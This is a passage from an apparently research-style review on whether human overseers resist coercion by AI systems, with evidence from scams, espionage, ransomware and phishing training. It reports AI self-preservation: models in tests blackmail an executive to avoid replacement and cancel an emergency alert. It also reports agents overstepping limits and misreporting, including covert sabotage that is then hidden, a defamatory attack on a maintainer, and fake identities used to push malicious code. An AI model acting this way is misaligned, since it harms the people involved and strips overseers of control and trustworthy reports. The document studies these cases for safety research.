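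The scam industry gives some evidence that patience isn't enough. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, most of them trafficking victims forced to work there. All 34 interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate or polish messages. But when it was time to press a victim for money, the operations handed the conversation to senior human staff. Insiders said this stage required improvisation and quick responses to resistance. This is weak evidence about what a current model could do, because the managers may have been cautious about risking weeks of work on a new tool, and language models have improved since.

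Personal detail has had mixed results in studies of persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and others, in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were considerably more persuasive, and a 2025 study by Hackenburg's team, in which personalisation helped only a little. Both concern how to word an argument, whereas a blackmailer uses personal detail as leverage and to prove that the threat is real. The Social Security calls are a better guide to that use, because callers who already knew something about their targets were more likely to get paid.

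Perceived expertise has more evidence behind it than the other advantages do. Volunteers followed a robot through smoke after watching it get lost, and people in the debating experiments could barely distinguish a model's true claims from its false ones. Knowing the subject helped them only slightly. The models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

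## What AI systems have done in tests and in the world

In tests, AI systems have written threats to fictional people, but researchers have not had them threaten human volunteers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known of these tests in June 2025. They concern *agentic misalignment*, in which an AI agent pursues its own aims against the wishes of the people it works for.

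### The blackmail tests of 2025

*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes how researchers told each of 16 models that it was working as an email agent for a company. They let it read the company's emails and send its own, and usually gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle planned to wipe and replace the model at 5 p.m., and that he was having an affair. In some versions, they also showed that colleagues had tried and failed to change Kyle's mind.

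The models usually blackmailed Kyle. Fortune (2025) gives the rates for five of them: 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. One Claude message ended: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." It contains leverage, a deadline, and an assurance that complying will prevent the harm. It doesn't tell Kyle to keep quiet, but the information it threatens to reveal already gives him a reason to.

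None of the models blackmailed Kyle in control runs with no threat of replacement, so finding a secret did not by itself lead to blackmail. When they did face replacement, they often blackmailed him even if they had no assigned goal and the replacement shared their aims, which suggests that the prospect of being replaced was enough.

In a more extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. On average, the models cancelled it about 60 percent of the time. This would remove an overseer without his cooperation, so his ability to resist pressure would not matter.

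### Were the scenes too contrived?

The emails left the model with two real options, accepting replacement or blackmailing Kyle. A real company's emails would seldom together reveal an affair, a shutdown plan and proof that polite objections had failed. Salib accepts that many of the models would have tried persuasion first if they had not read about those failures. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. The 96 percent figure is therefore not a forecast of how often an email agent would blackmail its manager.

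The researchers reply that they never meant it as one. They were looking for any situation in which a model would do this without being told to, because safety training is supposed to hold in strange situations too. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) similarly defend their newer simulations as concrete failures that developers can measure and guard against.

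That reply is enough to defend the claim that models can do this, but it leaves open whether the artificial scenes made blackmail more or less likely. There is evidence for both. When Anthropic prompted the models to consider whether they were in a test, they behaved better in the runs where they suspected they were. Salib infers that they would behave worse in real use. But in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude treated such test scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude. If their explanation is right, models might blackmail people less often during a routine software replacement in an ordinary office than they did in the test.

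### What newer models do

According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic says that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 (released in October 2025) onward has a perfect score on this evaluation, meaning that none of them blackmailed Kyle. However, Anthropic withheld Haiku 4.5's full results because the model often said that it recognised the scenes as tests, and the company did not trust its behaviour there as a guide to real emergencies. Willison (2025) quotes this explanation from the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes a model's test results.

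Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original misbehaviour in tests to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no practice at using tools. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of the AI behaving well in scenarios like the tests. This reduced misbehaviour across three tests, including one for blackmail, only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on answers in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well.

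The training on advice also improved behaviour on broader tests, while training on near-copies of the blackmail scene risked lowering the blackmail rate without improving much else. Training on near-copies brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models trained on such scenes. A blackmail rate of zero is therefore better evidence of good behaviour in a later Claude model than in either of those two.

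The scenes are also famous by now, which makes them poor tests for any new model. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a small replication of the blackmail scene and a corporate espionage scene, in which models from several companies took no harmful action in 48 runs. Even if the models had never encountered the scenes, zero in 48 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. The paper concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

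Models can also coerce without knowing a damaging secret about their target. *Andon Labs* describes a simulation in which AI agents ran competing vending machines and were told in their prompt that only the most profitable would keep operating. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview got a competitor to depend on it for wholesale stock, then threatened to cut off the supply in order to dictate prices. The model created this leverage itself, whereas in the blackmail tests researchers had planted it in the emails. A hospital that relies on an agent for its rota and records gives that agent similar leverage over a reviewer, even one with nothing to hide.

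In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures in models from six companies. Most of the failures they describe involve bypassing people rather than threatening them. In one simulation, a project lead had overruled a research agent's objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the agent, interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Of the 11 other models in that test, only one interfered covertly, and only once. Several others often interfered openly, by pausing the work and telling the team.

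In one of the covert runs, Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the job, the team would notice and restart it. A threat also alerts the overseer that something is wrong. Some of the fall in blackmail could therefore come from models using less noticeable methods to reach the same goals, though Anthropic's improved training is probably a better explanation for Claude. The lead in that run eventually got the truth by asking specific questions, such as whether the job had used the approved files. That is a single transcript from a search designed to find interesting failures, and 20 runs per model are too few to rank the models.

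In another of these simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. The threat came from the user. A colleague who wants a request approved could use an AI to blackmail an overseer in the same way, and wouldn't have to convince her that software would carry out a threat.

### The half that nobody measures

These tests all end once the model has acted. Kyle exists only in emails, so the tests don't show how often real executives would give in to blackmail. The danger depends as much on that rate as on how often models make threats. Suppose a model sends the threat in 96 percent of situations like Kyle's. Blackmail would save the model in about 5 percent of those situations if 5 percent of real executives would cancel the wipe, and in 48 percent if half would.

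Researchers could show people the message and ask what they would do in Kyle's place, but people would probably be too optimistic, as nurses were when they predicted how they would respond to the unknown doctor's order.

A real Kyle would also have options that the tests leave out. He could cut off the agent's email at four o'clock, before it had sent anything, and the threat would then fail unless the agent had already scheduled the messages. An overseer who can stop a system can use that power to block a threat, whereas a scam victim has no such power over a caller. The hospital reviewer can only approve or refuse requests, so she would have to tell someone else about the threat and have them stop the system.

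### The matplotlib case

Outside the laboratory, the closest case is an AI agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer. In February 2026 it submitted a change to matplotlib's code. The project had been receiving many poor contributions from AI tools, so it required a human who could show they understood each change. Shambaugh closed the agent's request as a matter of routine.

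The agent then searched the internet for information about Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy and presented invented details as fact. The post came eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity. The agent published an apology before the stretch ended, but the original post stayed online. Shambaugh gave his account publicly on 12 February.

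The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and called the project a kind of social experiment. The operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work, and answer comments without asking for approval. They denied telling it to attack Shambaugh's profile and denied reading the post before it was published. One line of the statement reads as an admission that the operator did tell the agent what to say. The line sits among denials and may be a typing error, so it is unclear whether the operator did. After complaints arrived, the operator told the agent only to act more professionally.

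The agent also had a personality file, which it could edit. The file described it as a programming god and included instructions not to stand down or let anyone intimidate it, but also not to be an asshole. The operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh points out that nothing in the file looks like the tricks people normally use to get around a model's safety training.

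Nobody has verified the operator's account, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down their part. Shambaugh, a careful observer but also the victim, estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. Which of these is true matters for judging the model's own tendencies, but Shambaugh would have faced much the same post in any of the three cases.

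The pressure does not seem to have worked. In his posts, Shambaugh shows no sign of reconsidering the code, and he reports that his public reply has contained the damage to his reputation "for now". But the agent gave him no warning, so he never had to choose between approving the code and suffering the attack. Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. It could also have been punishment, or the agent may have been imitating the angry posts of rejected programmers. Other maintainers might now hesitate to reject an agent's code, but nobody has counted how many do.

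Shambaugh was also unusually hard to frighten. He knew how these agents worked and had already recognised the author as one, so he did not have to worry that an obsessive stranger might come to his house. Most overseers lack this kind of knowledge, which the persuasion knowledge model terms agent knowledge. He had also removed his personal information from data brokers, and he had hours free that day to write a reply. He calls himself a uniquely well-prepared first target. One person's resistance in such favourable conditions is weak evidence of how most overseers would respond.

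### Agents that approached real people under false names

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a more serious incident in August 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

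In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to persuade the project's maintainer, a real person, to approve it. The maintainer caught the code and rejected it. The institute found no real-world harm from any of the actions.

AISI writes that the agent used its false identities to "pressure" the maintainer, but describes no threat. This was deception, because the plan depended on the maintainer being wrong about who was asking and what the code did. The maintainer stood to lose nothing by refusing, though a crowd of apparent strangers who all want the same thing may feel like pressure.

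The refusal offers limited reassurance about coercion, because the maintainer could expose the deception by reading the code. Someone being blackmailed may already know that the request is bad, and inspecting it more closely doesn't remove the threat. AISI also warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI had full records of its 122 runs, so its count, unlike counts of scams, does not depend on victims coming forward. The count is therefore some evidence of what agents try when they seek a person's approval. These agents used false identities, and AISI mentions no threats in its account of the most significant actions. Perhaps the agents had no leverage over people they had only just found online. An agent with access to a year of a hospital's email would have more material for threats.

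The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The institute can't yet say when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

Agents in separate runs can find each other's work and build on it without any human arranging it. In one case, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. This is relevant to whether separate copies of a model would support each other's threats, but these agents shared a task, so it doesn't show that copies in different hospitals would share an interest.

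### AI overseers under pressure from other agents

Smith and colleagues recorded both the threats and the responses to them, but the overseers in their experiment were AI models checking another agent's requests. The table shows how many percentage points each instruction to the requesting agent added to the approval rate. The last column includes only conversations in which the agent tried the assigned method and otherwise followed its instructions.

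| Instruction to the requesting agent | All conversations | Only those where it tried |
|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 5.7 | 15.0 |
| Persuade | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Deceive | 31.2 | 35.5 |

The two coercion figures differ largely because one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused to coerce in 95 percent of its conversations. The lower figure therefore reflects refusals by the AI as well as resistance by overseers. Smith and colleagues think the higher figure overstates the effect, because the conversations in which an agent used coercion may differ in other ways.

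All three effects are probably somewhat inflated, because an agent with one of these instructions could keep trying after a refusal, while the comparison conversations ended at the overseer's first decision. Coercion raised approvals by about 14 points when the overseer was reviewing code and 9 when it was checking research methods, but had no detectable effect when the overseer was checking compliance with data protection rules.

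When the overseers rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the threat 80 percent of the time, and 77 percent of the time they said it had no bearing on their assessment. When they approved one, they never gave the threat as a reason. The arguments that nearly always came with the threats may have persuaded them or, as Smith and colleagues suggest, given them a respectable excuse for giving in. If human overseers behave the same way, a manager will not be able to identify coerced approvals by reading the written reasons for them.

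The coercion results may not apply to people, who have families and reputations to protect. The deception finding seems more likely to apply, since participants in the debating experiments could hardly tell a model's false claims from its true ones. The study doesn't show that deception is also the greater danger for human overseers, because its AI overseer could believe lies but could barely be hurt by threats.

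## Records of vetted staff and organisations under pressure

A professional overseer would probably have passed a background check, had some training, and worked for an employer with lawyers and a security team. Nobody has recorded how such people respond to threats from an AI system, but records do exist of government employees who became spies, organisations that faced ransom demands, and managers who took orders from a hoax caller.

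### Spies who acted under coercion

Blackmail is rare in American espionage cases, although it is a familiar explanation for treason. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, written for the US defence department's personnel security research centre, Herbig (2017) studied 209 people who had committed espionage or related offences since 1947. Most held a security clearance when they began. The table groups them by when they started.

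| Began | People | Coercion was the sole or main motive | Coercion played any part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 5 | 7 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 0 | 2 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 0 | 2 |

Coercion played some part for 11 of the 209 people, or about 5 percent, while money was the sole or main motive for 102. The decline in coercion is probably not due to chance. All five people whose main motive was coercion were in the first group, which would happen only about three times in a thousand if those five cases were distributed at random among the 209.

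Herbig attributes the decline to the loss of two kinds of leverage. Foreign intelligence services could no longer threaten people's relatives behind the Iron Curtain once it fell, and their threats to expose people as gay lost force as acceptance grew. The US government had itself strengthened the second threat by dismissing gay employees, because exposure then meant losing a job as well as privacy.

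The dates only partly fit this explanation. By Herbig's account, both pressures largely disappeared from the 1990s onward, but coercion was not the main motive for anyone who began spying in the 1980s, even though the Berlin Wall stood until late 1989. Coercion probably declined first for another reason. Many young servicemen tried to sell secrets in the 1980s, and a foreign service with willing sellers has less need to threaten anyone.

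These figures don't show how often cleared staff resist coercion. The database leaves out employees who refused a blackmailer and reported the threat, because they committed no offence, and those who gave in but were never caught. The 11 known cases would mean that about 1 percent gave in if foreign services had threatened 1,000 employees since 1947, but half if they had threatened 22.

Herbig accepts that undiscovered spies exist. Coerced spies could be especially hard to find because they may not be paid, and unexplained wealth is one of the signs investigators look for. Spies who have been caught, however, have good reason to claim coercion, since it makes them look less guilty. For some of the 209, the only evidence of motive is their own later explanation.

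Vetting may also have kept coercion rare by keeping vulnerable people out of these jobs. Since 1953, American background investigators have checked whether blackmail or pressure on relatives abroad could make someone betray secrets. Such screening would protect an organisation without making anyone better at resisting threats. It would help less against an AI system that reads staff email, because the system could find leverage that arose after the check.

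Recruiters seem to have done better with kindness than with threats. *Ingratiation*, the wish to please a relative, friend or handler, was among the motives of 6 people in the first group and 22 in the last. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, gave secrets to a friend who took him to restaurants, paid for his gambling in Las Vegas, and offered the prospect of a partnership in a consulting firm. The friend said the information was for Taiwan, but he was sending it to China. In a hidden-camera video, Bergersen worries that he will go to jail if anyone finds out. His friend could have blackmailed him by then, but apparently had no need to. An overseer might likewise give a first improper approval as a favour to an AI system that had been helpful for a year.

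### How many organisations pay a ransom

*Ransomware* is software that locks an organisation out of its files by encrypting them. The attackers demand money for the key, and many also copy data and threaten to publish it. Ransomware cases fill a gap in the evidence from threat scams, where the harm is invented, because the victims can see that their files are locked. The victims also have the resources of an employer.

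The best figures on ransom payments come from the Netherlands. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues combined police reports with the files of an incident response company, which helps victims recover. Victims paid in 121 of 430 attacks (28 percent) from 2019 to 2022. The rate rose from 19 percent in 2019 to 35 percent in 2020, then fell to 27 percent by 2022.

Most of the more recent figures come from companies that sell security services, and the figures conflict. Verizon's annual study of data breaches, quoted in Paubox's *Why 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay last year*, implies that 35 percent of victims paid in 2024 and 31 percent in 2025. Coveware, an incident response company, found lower rates, 28 percent in early 2024 and 23 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Ransomware payments hit record low* (Paganini, 2025). Coveware's *Adverse cyber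 extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports another record low among its clients in the second quarter of 2026.

Figures from Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency payments, show a much steeper fall. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's payment rates as 63.8 percent for 2024 and 28.8 percent for 2025. Claimed attacks rose by half in 2025. With the same number of payers, that increase would have lowered the rate to about 43 percent, so some of the fall may come from criminals claiming more attacks.

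Surveys show no clear decline in the share of ransomware victims who pay. In Sophos's *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48 percent of victims whose data was encrypted paid, close to the four-year average of about half. A Proofpoint survey puts the worldwide share at 54 percent, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). Sophos's figure leaves out victims who faced only a threat to publish data, who seem to pay less often; among Coveware's clients, 15 percent of such victims paid.

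Organisations that call in specialists probably pay less often than they used to, though between a quarter and a half of all victims still seem to pay. These rates can't be applied directly to one person with ten minutes to decide, because they describe decisions by organisations, which usually have days.

Coveware thinks victims have become more doubtful about what they get for paying, and two findings give them reason to doubt. When police infiltrated the LockBit gang's operations, they found that the criminals often kept the data of victims who had paid. In the Proofpoint survey, 22 percent of British organisations that paid faced further demands. This supports the theory that a threat works less well when its target doesn't believe that complying will end it.

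The change is also visible when attackers threaten to publish stolen data. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about 25 percent of victims paid in one large data theft campaign in 2021. At the time, many victims could not work out what the attackers had taken and saw payment as a way to end the problem. The payment rate in a single campaign is not strictly comparable with the rate among Coveware's clients in a given quarter, but the direction of change matches Coveware's other figures.

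### What backups change

In the Dutch data, payment depended heavily on whether the victim could restore its files.

| Backups | Attacks | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 27% |
| Had backups but could not restore from them | 78 | 58% |
| Could restore some of the data | 87 | 28% |
| Could restore all of the data | 122 | 11% |

Organisations with no backups paid ransoms less often than those whose backups failed, probably because organisations with valuable data are more likely to make backups. Among organisations with backups, 58 percent paid when restoring failed and 11 percent paid when it fully worked. Fully working backups were still associated with much less frequent payment after Meurs and colleagues adjusted for insurance, revenue, data theft and other factors, though weaker attackers or better-run IT departments may explain part of the gap.

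University of Twente's *Ransomware* (2025), a summary of Meurs's doctoral research, says that organisations with recoverable backups are 27 times less likely to pay the ransom. That number appears to be an odds ratio from the adjusted analysis, and reading it as a ratio of payment rates exaggerates the difference. In the table, victims with full backups paid at about two fifths the rate of those with no backups, and a fifth the rate of those whose backups failed.

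Meurs told Computer Weekly that criminals always try to delete backups. An AI agent with administrator rights could do the same to whatever fallback its overseers relied on, such as a manual way of keeping patient records, so the fallback has to be out of its reach. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre's yearly overview, *Jaarbeeld Ransomware 2025*, reports that 72 percent of victims had a usable backup, but it gives no payment rate.

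### When the threat to publish may be a bluff

A backup does not stop attackers from publishing stolen data, which is closer to the threat the hospital reviewer faces. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) examined 452 attacks in *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*. In about half, they could not establish whether the attackers had stolen any data, even with hindsight.

In four of the six cases described in detail, the attackers claimed to have data but offered no proof, and the victims doubted them. Nothing from those four cases appeared on the criminals' websites, though criminals don't publish everything they steal. Two of the four victims paid anyway because they could not restore their files.

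In the other two cases, the attackers sent a list of stolen files. One victim had backups but paid to keep its customers' data private. The other saw from the list that the files were unimportant and refused to pay, and the attackers published them. The six examples show that proof can help either side, but because they were chosen, they can't show how often any of this happens.

The paper also includes a mathematical model of the victim's decision. The most that a victim will pay is roughly

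*V* + *α* × *T* − *L*,

where *V* is the recovery cost that paying would save, *α* is the chance that the attackers really have the data, *T* is the harm from publication, and *L* is the legal and other cost of paying. With values that Meurs and colleagues chose to resemble real attacks (*V* = 20, *α* = 0.6, *T* = 10 and *L* = 10), the victim will pay up to 16. If the victim learns that nothing was stolen, *α* falls to zero and it will still pay up to 10. But if a good backup reduces *V* to 2, the total is −2 and the victim refuses, even though it still thinks the theft is more likely than not.

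In this example, a fallback reduces the attackers' leverage more than exposing the bluff does, because most of that leverage comes from the locked files. With other numbers, exposing the bluff could matter more. An overseer could face a similar combination, such as a threat to publish her letters and a warning that the medication system will fail without the requested change. Finding out that the agent has no letters would not help her with the medication system.

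In the model, however, making false claims of theft harder can sometimes benefit criminals, because victims become more willing to believe the remaining claims. If a hospital became good at exposing an AI system's bluffs, its staff would have more reason to fear any threat it could not expose as a bluff. They would then need protection, such as an amnesty, from the consequences.

NCC Group's *We wait because we know you inside the ransomware negotiation economics*, a study of more than 700 negotiations in 2019 and 2020, found that in many cases the attacker was willing to extend the deadline. Asking for more time may therefore be worth trying, though it would fail against an AI agent that had already scheduled the messages it threatened to send.

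### Outside help that went with more payment

Relatives and colleagues often helped people resist in the scam reports and obedience experiments. In the Dutch ransomware data, however, using the incident response company was associated with paying more often. About half of its clients paid, compared with 21 percent of victims that only reported the attack to the police. Clients that also went to the police paid just as often as the company's other clients.

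Meurs and colleagues had expected this, because organisations in worse trouble are more likely to seek expert help. Their adjusted analysis still shows a large difference, but it can't account for everything that makes an attack serious. The company may also have made paying easier, since it guides clients through the process and may negotiate a discount. The pattern is not universal, as Coveware's clients seem to pay less often than the organisations in surveys.

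An incident response company works for the victim, and paying the attacker may be the victim's cheapest option. Anyone helping the hospital reviewer could face the same conflict of interest if their main concern was to spare her embarrassment, because approving the request might be best for her but bad for the patients.

### The caller who said he was a police officer

Over about a decade, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded managers of American restaurants and shops to detain and strip-search employees. Andrew Wolfson, who investigated the hoaxes for the Louisville *Courier-Journal* in 2005, counted about 70 calls in some 30 states.

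The best-known call came in April 2004 at a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky. The caller told an assistant manager that an 18-year-old employee was suspected of theft and had to be searched at the restaurant. He also claimed to have the store manager on another line. The assistant manager took away the employee's clothes. When she had to return to the counter, the caller told her to find someone she trusted to take over. She called in her fiancé, who sexually assaulted the employee on the caller's instructions. The ordeal lasted more than three hours.

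Several features of the job made obeying easier. Dealing with a suspected theft is part of a manager's work, so the first request seemed routine, and each later one went a little further. The restaurant was busy, so the assistant manager had little time to think. She had authority over the employee but not over the police, and she believed her boss already knew what was happening.

McDonald's manual prohibited strip searches, and the company knew about earlier hoaxes, but neither protected the employee. Hospital rules similarly prohibited the telephone orders that nurses obeyed in Hofling's experiment. In 2007 a jury awarded the employee about $6 million. It also awarded damages to the assistant manager, who said nobody had warned her.

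A cook had refused to take part early on, but he walked away and the call continued. Later, a maintenance worker refused and told the assistant manager that it was wrong. He had no authority over her, but he made her doubt the story. She then phoned the store manager, who, contrary to the caller's claim, had not been speaking to any police officer, and realised that the call was a hoax.

The hoaxes are better evidence about obedience and deception than about coercion. In the Mount Washington call, the caller threatened the employee with jail, but the assistant manager seems to have believed she was helping the police. As with scam complaints, the number of reported calls does not show how often such calls succeed. Police charged a Florida man over the Mount Washington call, but a jury acquitted him in 2006.

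### Which protections hold up across the records

The records give little reason to rely on position or training alone. Cleared officials became spies, and a manager broke her company's rules because she believed a stranger. But neither record compares them with untrained people under the same pressure, so training may still help. Seniority can also attract attackers. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns senior law firm partners that extortion groups are using the phone numbers and biographies on their firms' websites to plan deceptive calls to them.

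The case for removing leverage is stronger. Backups provide the best evidence for it, and the decline of coerced espionage also supports it, despite the problem with the dates of that decline. The hoaxes don't test the idea because the caller had no obvious leverage over the managers.

The evidence for involving another person is more mixed. The maintenance worker helped to end the Mount Washington call, but the assistant manager's fiancé, whom she had chosen because she trusted him, made it far worse. Trusted people have also drawn others into espionage. Herbig found that among recruited spies in the United States who were American and began spying after 1990, 40 percent had been recruited by family or friends. The reviewer would therefore be safer with a colleague who has no stake in keeping her letters private, can contact the security team directly, and has not already heard the agent's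 version of events.

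## What has been shown to stop scams

Records of people under pressure suggest that colleagues and backups help them resist, but people who had such help also differed in other ways from those who didn't. Trials avoid this problem because researchers choose at random who gets a measure. There have been large trials of fraud lessons, phishing training and warnings, but the evidence on bank staff, holds and call-backs is weaker. Most of the trials used false offers and fake emails, so their results apply more to bluffs, which stop working once the target sees through them, than to threats the other side can carry out.

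### Short lessons about fraud

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022), in *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?*, measured how much a short lesson helps and how fast its effect fades. They randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to watch a three-minute video, read the same material as text, or get no lesson. The lesson covered five tricks investment fraudsters use, such as promising enormous returns and creating false urgency. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and one legitimate one.

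People who got no lesson rated the frauds 5.4 on average and the legitimate offer 5.1, so they could not tell them apart. The lesson lowered the rating of the frauds by roughly 40 percent, to about 3.1. The rating of the legitimate offer fell much less, to 4.5 after the text and 4.8 after the video. The lesson mostly made people better at spotting fraud, but it also made them slightly warier of investing in general.

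Six months later, the benefit had gone for people who had seen only the original lesson. They rated the frauds 5.6 or 5.7, against 5.8 for people who had never had a lesson. Half of those who got the lesson were also meant to get a reminder after three months, and they averaged 5.2. After adjustment for other differences, the reminder group's rating was 9.5 percent below that of people with no lesson, so about a quarter of the original effect remained three months after the reminder.

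The lessons mainly helped people who did well on tests of reasoning and financial knowledge. Six months later, among the third with the lowest reasoning scores, those who had only read the text thought the frauds were less likely to lose them money than those who had no lesson did. Most professional overseers would probably belong to the group the lessons helped. But the participants were investing imaginary money and were not afraid.

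Lessons may also work only against the scam they describe. Burke and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Scheibe and others, who telephoned past fraud victims to warn them about particular schemes. Two to four weeks later, the warned victims were better at resisting a telemarketing pitch, especially if it used the scheme they had heard about. The tricks in Burke's video were meant to be more general, but they make an offer attractive, and some would not appear in a threat.

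Education about threats may also frighten people. Chanenson and colleagues describe a study by Chen and others in which migrant workers who engaged more with scam prevention messages became no better at assessing the risk of a scam, but their prevention skills improved when they felt less afraid and more confident that they could respond. A lesson on blackmail should therefore probably spend less time on how bad blackmail is and more on whom to call.

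A simpler approach is to change how people read a message, without teaching them about fraud. Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues (2021), in *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, showed 701 Americans a letter announcing a $500,000 prize. They told half of them to concentrate on the exact details, and the other half to imagine summing up the letter for friends or family in a sentence or two. The theory was that people who look for the gist tend to reason that no risk is better than some risk, while people who study the details tend to weigh a small risk against a large prize.

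Looking for the gist of the letter instead of studying its details did not reliably change people's willingness to call the number in it. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness averaged 3.5 among those who looked for the gist and 3.8 among those who studied the details, a gap that could easily be chance. Across both groups, 43 percent were inclined to call.

Yet three quarters of the participants judged the letter to be a scam. Even if everyone who believed it wanted to call, at least 18 percent of the sample must have been inclined to call a number they thought belonged to a scammer. Nolte and colleagues asked whether the letter was genuine only after several other questions, some of them about scams, so a few participants may have become suspicious only by then. Still, recognising a fraud, which is most of what fraud lessons teach, evidently doesn't always stop people from engaging with it.

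### Phishing training at work

Employers have tested training on a much larger scale by sending fake phishing emails to their own staff. An employee who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) evaluated this method among more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. For eight months in 2023, the hospital sent each employee one fake email a month. It assigned employees at random to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, whose members saw only an error message when they clicked.

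On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the email mattered far more. In the control group, fewer than 2 percent clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 31 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. An attacker who writes a better email can therefore raise the click rate by many times the amount the training lowered it.

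The hospital also requires a security course every year. Employees who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. This comparison was not randomised, but conscientious people presumably take the course on time, which should have made the course look more effective than it is.

One reason for the small effect is that few employees read the training. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of the sessions. In a given month, most employees saw no training page, because only those who clicked were sent to one. In earlier laboratory studies that found large benefits, volunteers spent several minutes on the material, and 15 minutes in one case.

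Employees who finished an interactive session, in which they had to answer questions, later had 19 percent lower odds of clicking than those who started one and left. They may have learned from it, or careful people may be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues lean towards learning, since people who finished a page of plain text showed no such advantage. But finishing a quiz takes more patience than pressing a button at the bottom of a page, so people who finished the quiz may already have been more careful than those who finished the text.

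*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that training made employees at one company more susceptible to phishing. Over 15 months, more than 14,000 employees received eight fake phishing emails, and half of them were assigned to see a voluntary training page if they fell for one. That half took a dangerous action, such as entering a password, 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times in the other half. In a questionnaire, 43 percent of the employees who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent took it as a sign that the company was protecting them from bad emails. False confidence may explain the result, but the questionnaire isn't enough to confirm it.

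*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up by Lain's team, found that training slightly reduced later failures, according to Ho and colleagues' summary. An email that only warned of consequences for failing again worked just as well. This suggests that employees benefit from a reminder that phishing exists, which need take no more than ten seconds, but learn little from the lesson itself.

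A low failure rate on each test can also add up to a high chance of failing at least once. In Lain's first experiment, employees clicked on just under 6 percent of the fake emails, but 32 percent of the employees clicked at least once in 15 months. That share would have been about 37 percent if every employee had been equally likely to click on every email, so the clicks did not come from a small careless minority. At the hospital, more than half of the staff clicked at some point in eight months. An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, and an AI system could keep trying with the same overseer.

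### What staff achieved by reporting

The employees in Lain's experiment were much more useful as lookouts. The company gave about 21,000 of them a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10 percent of the reports on a fake email arrived within five minutes of its delivery, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that out of 100 employees who received the same phishing email, 8 to 25 would report it, and at least one would very probably do so within five minutes.

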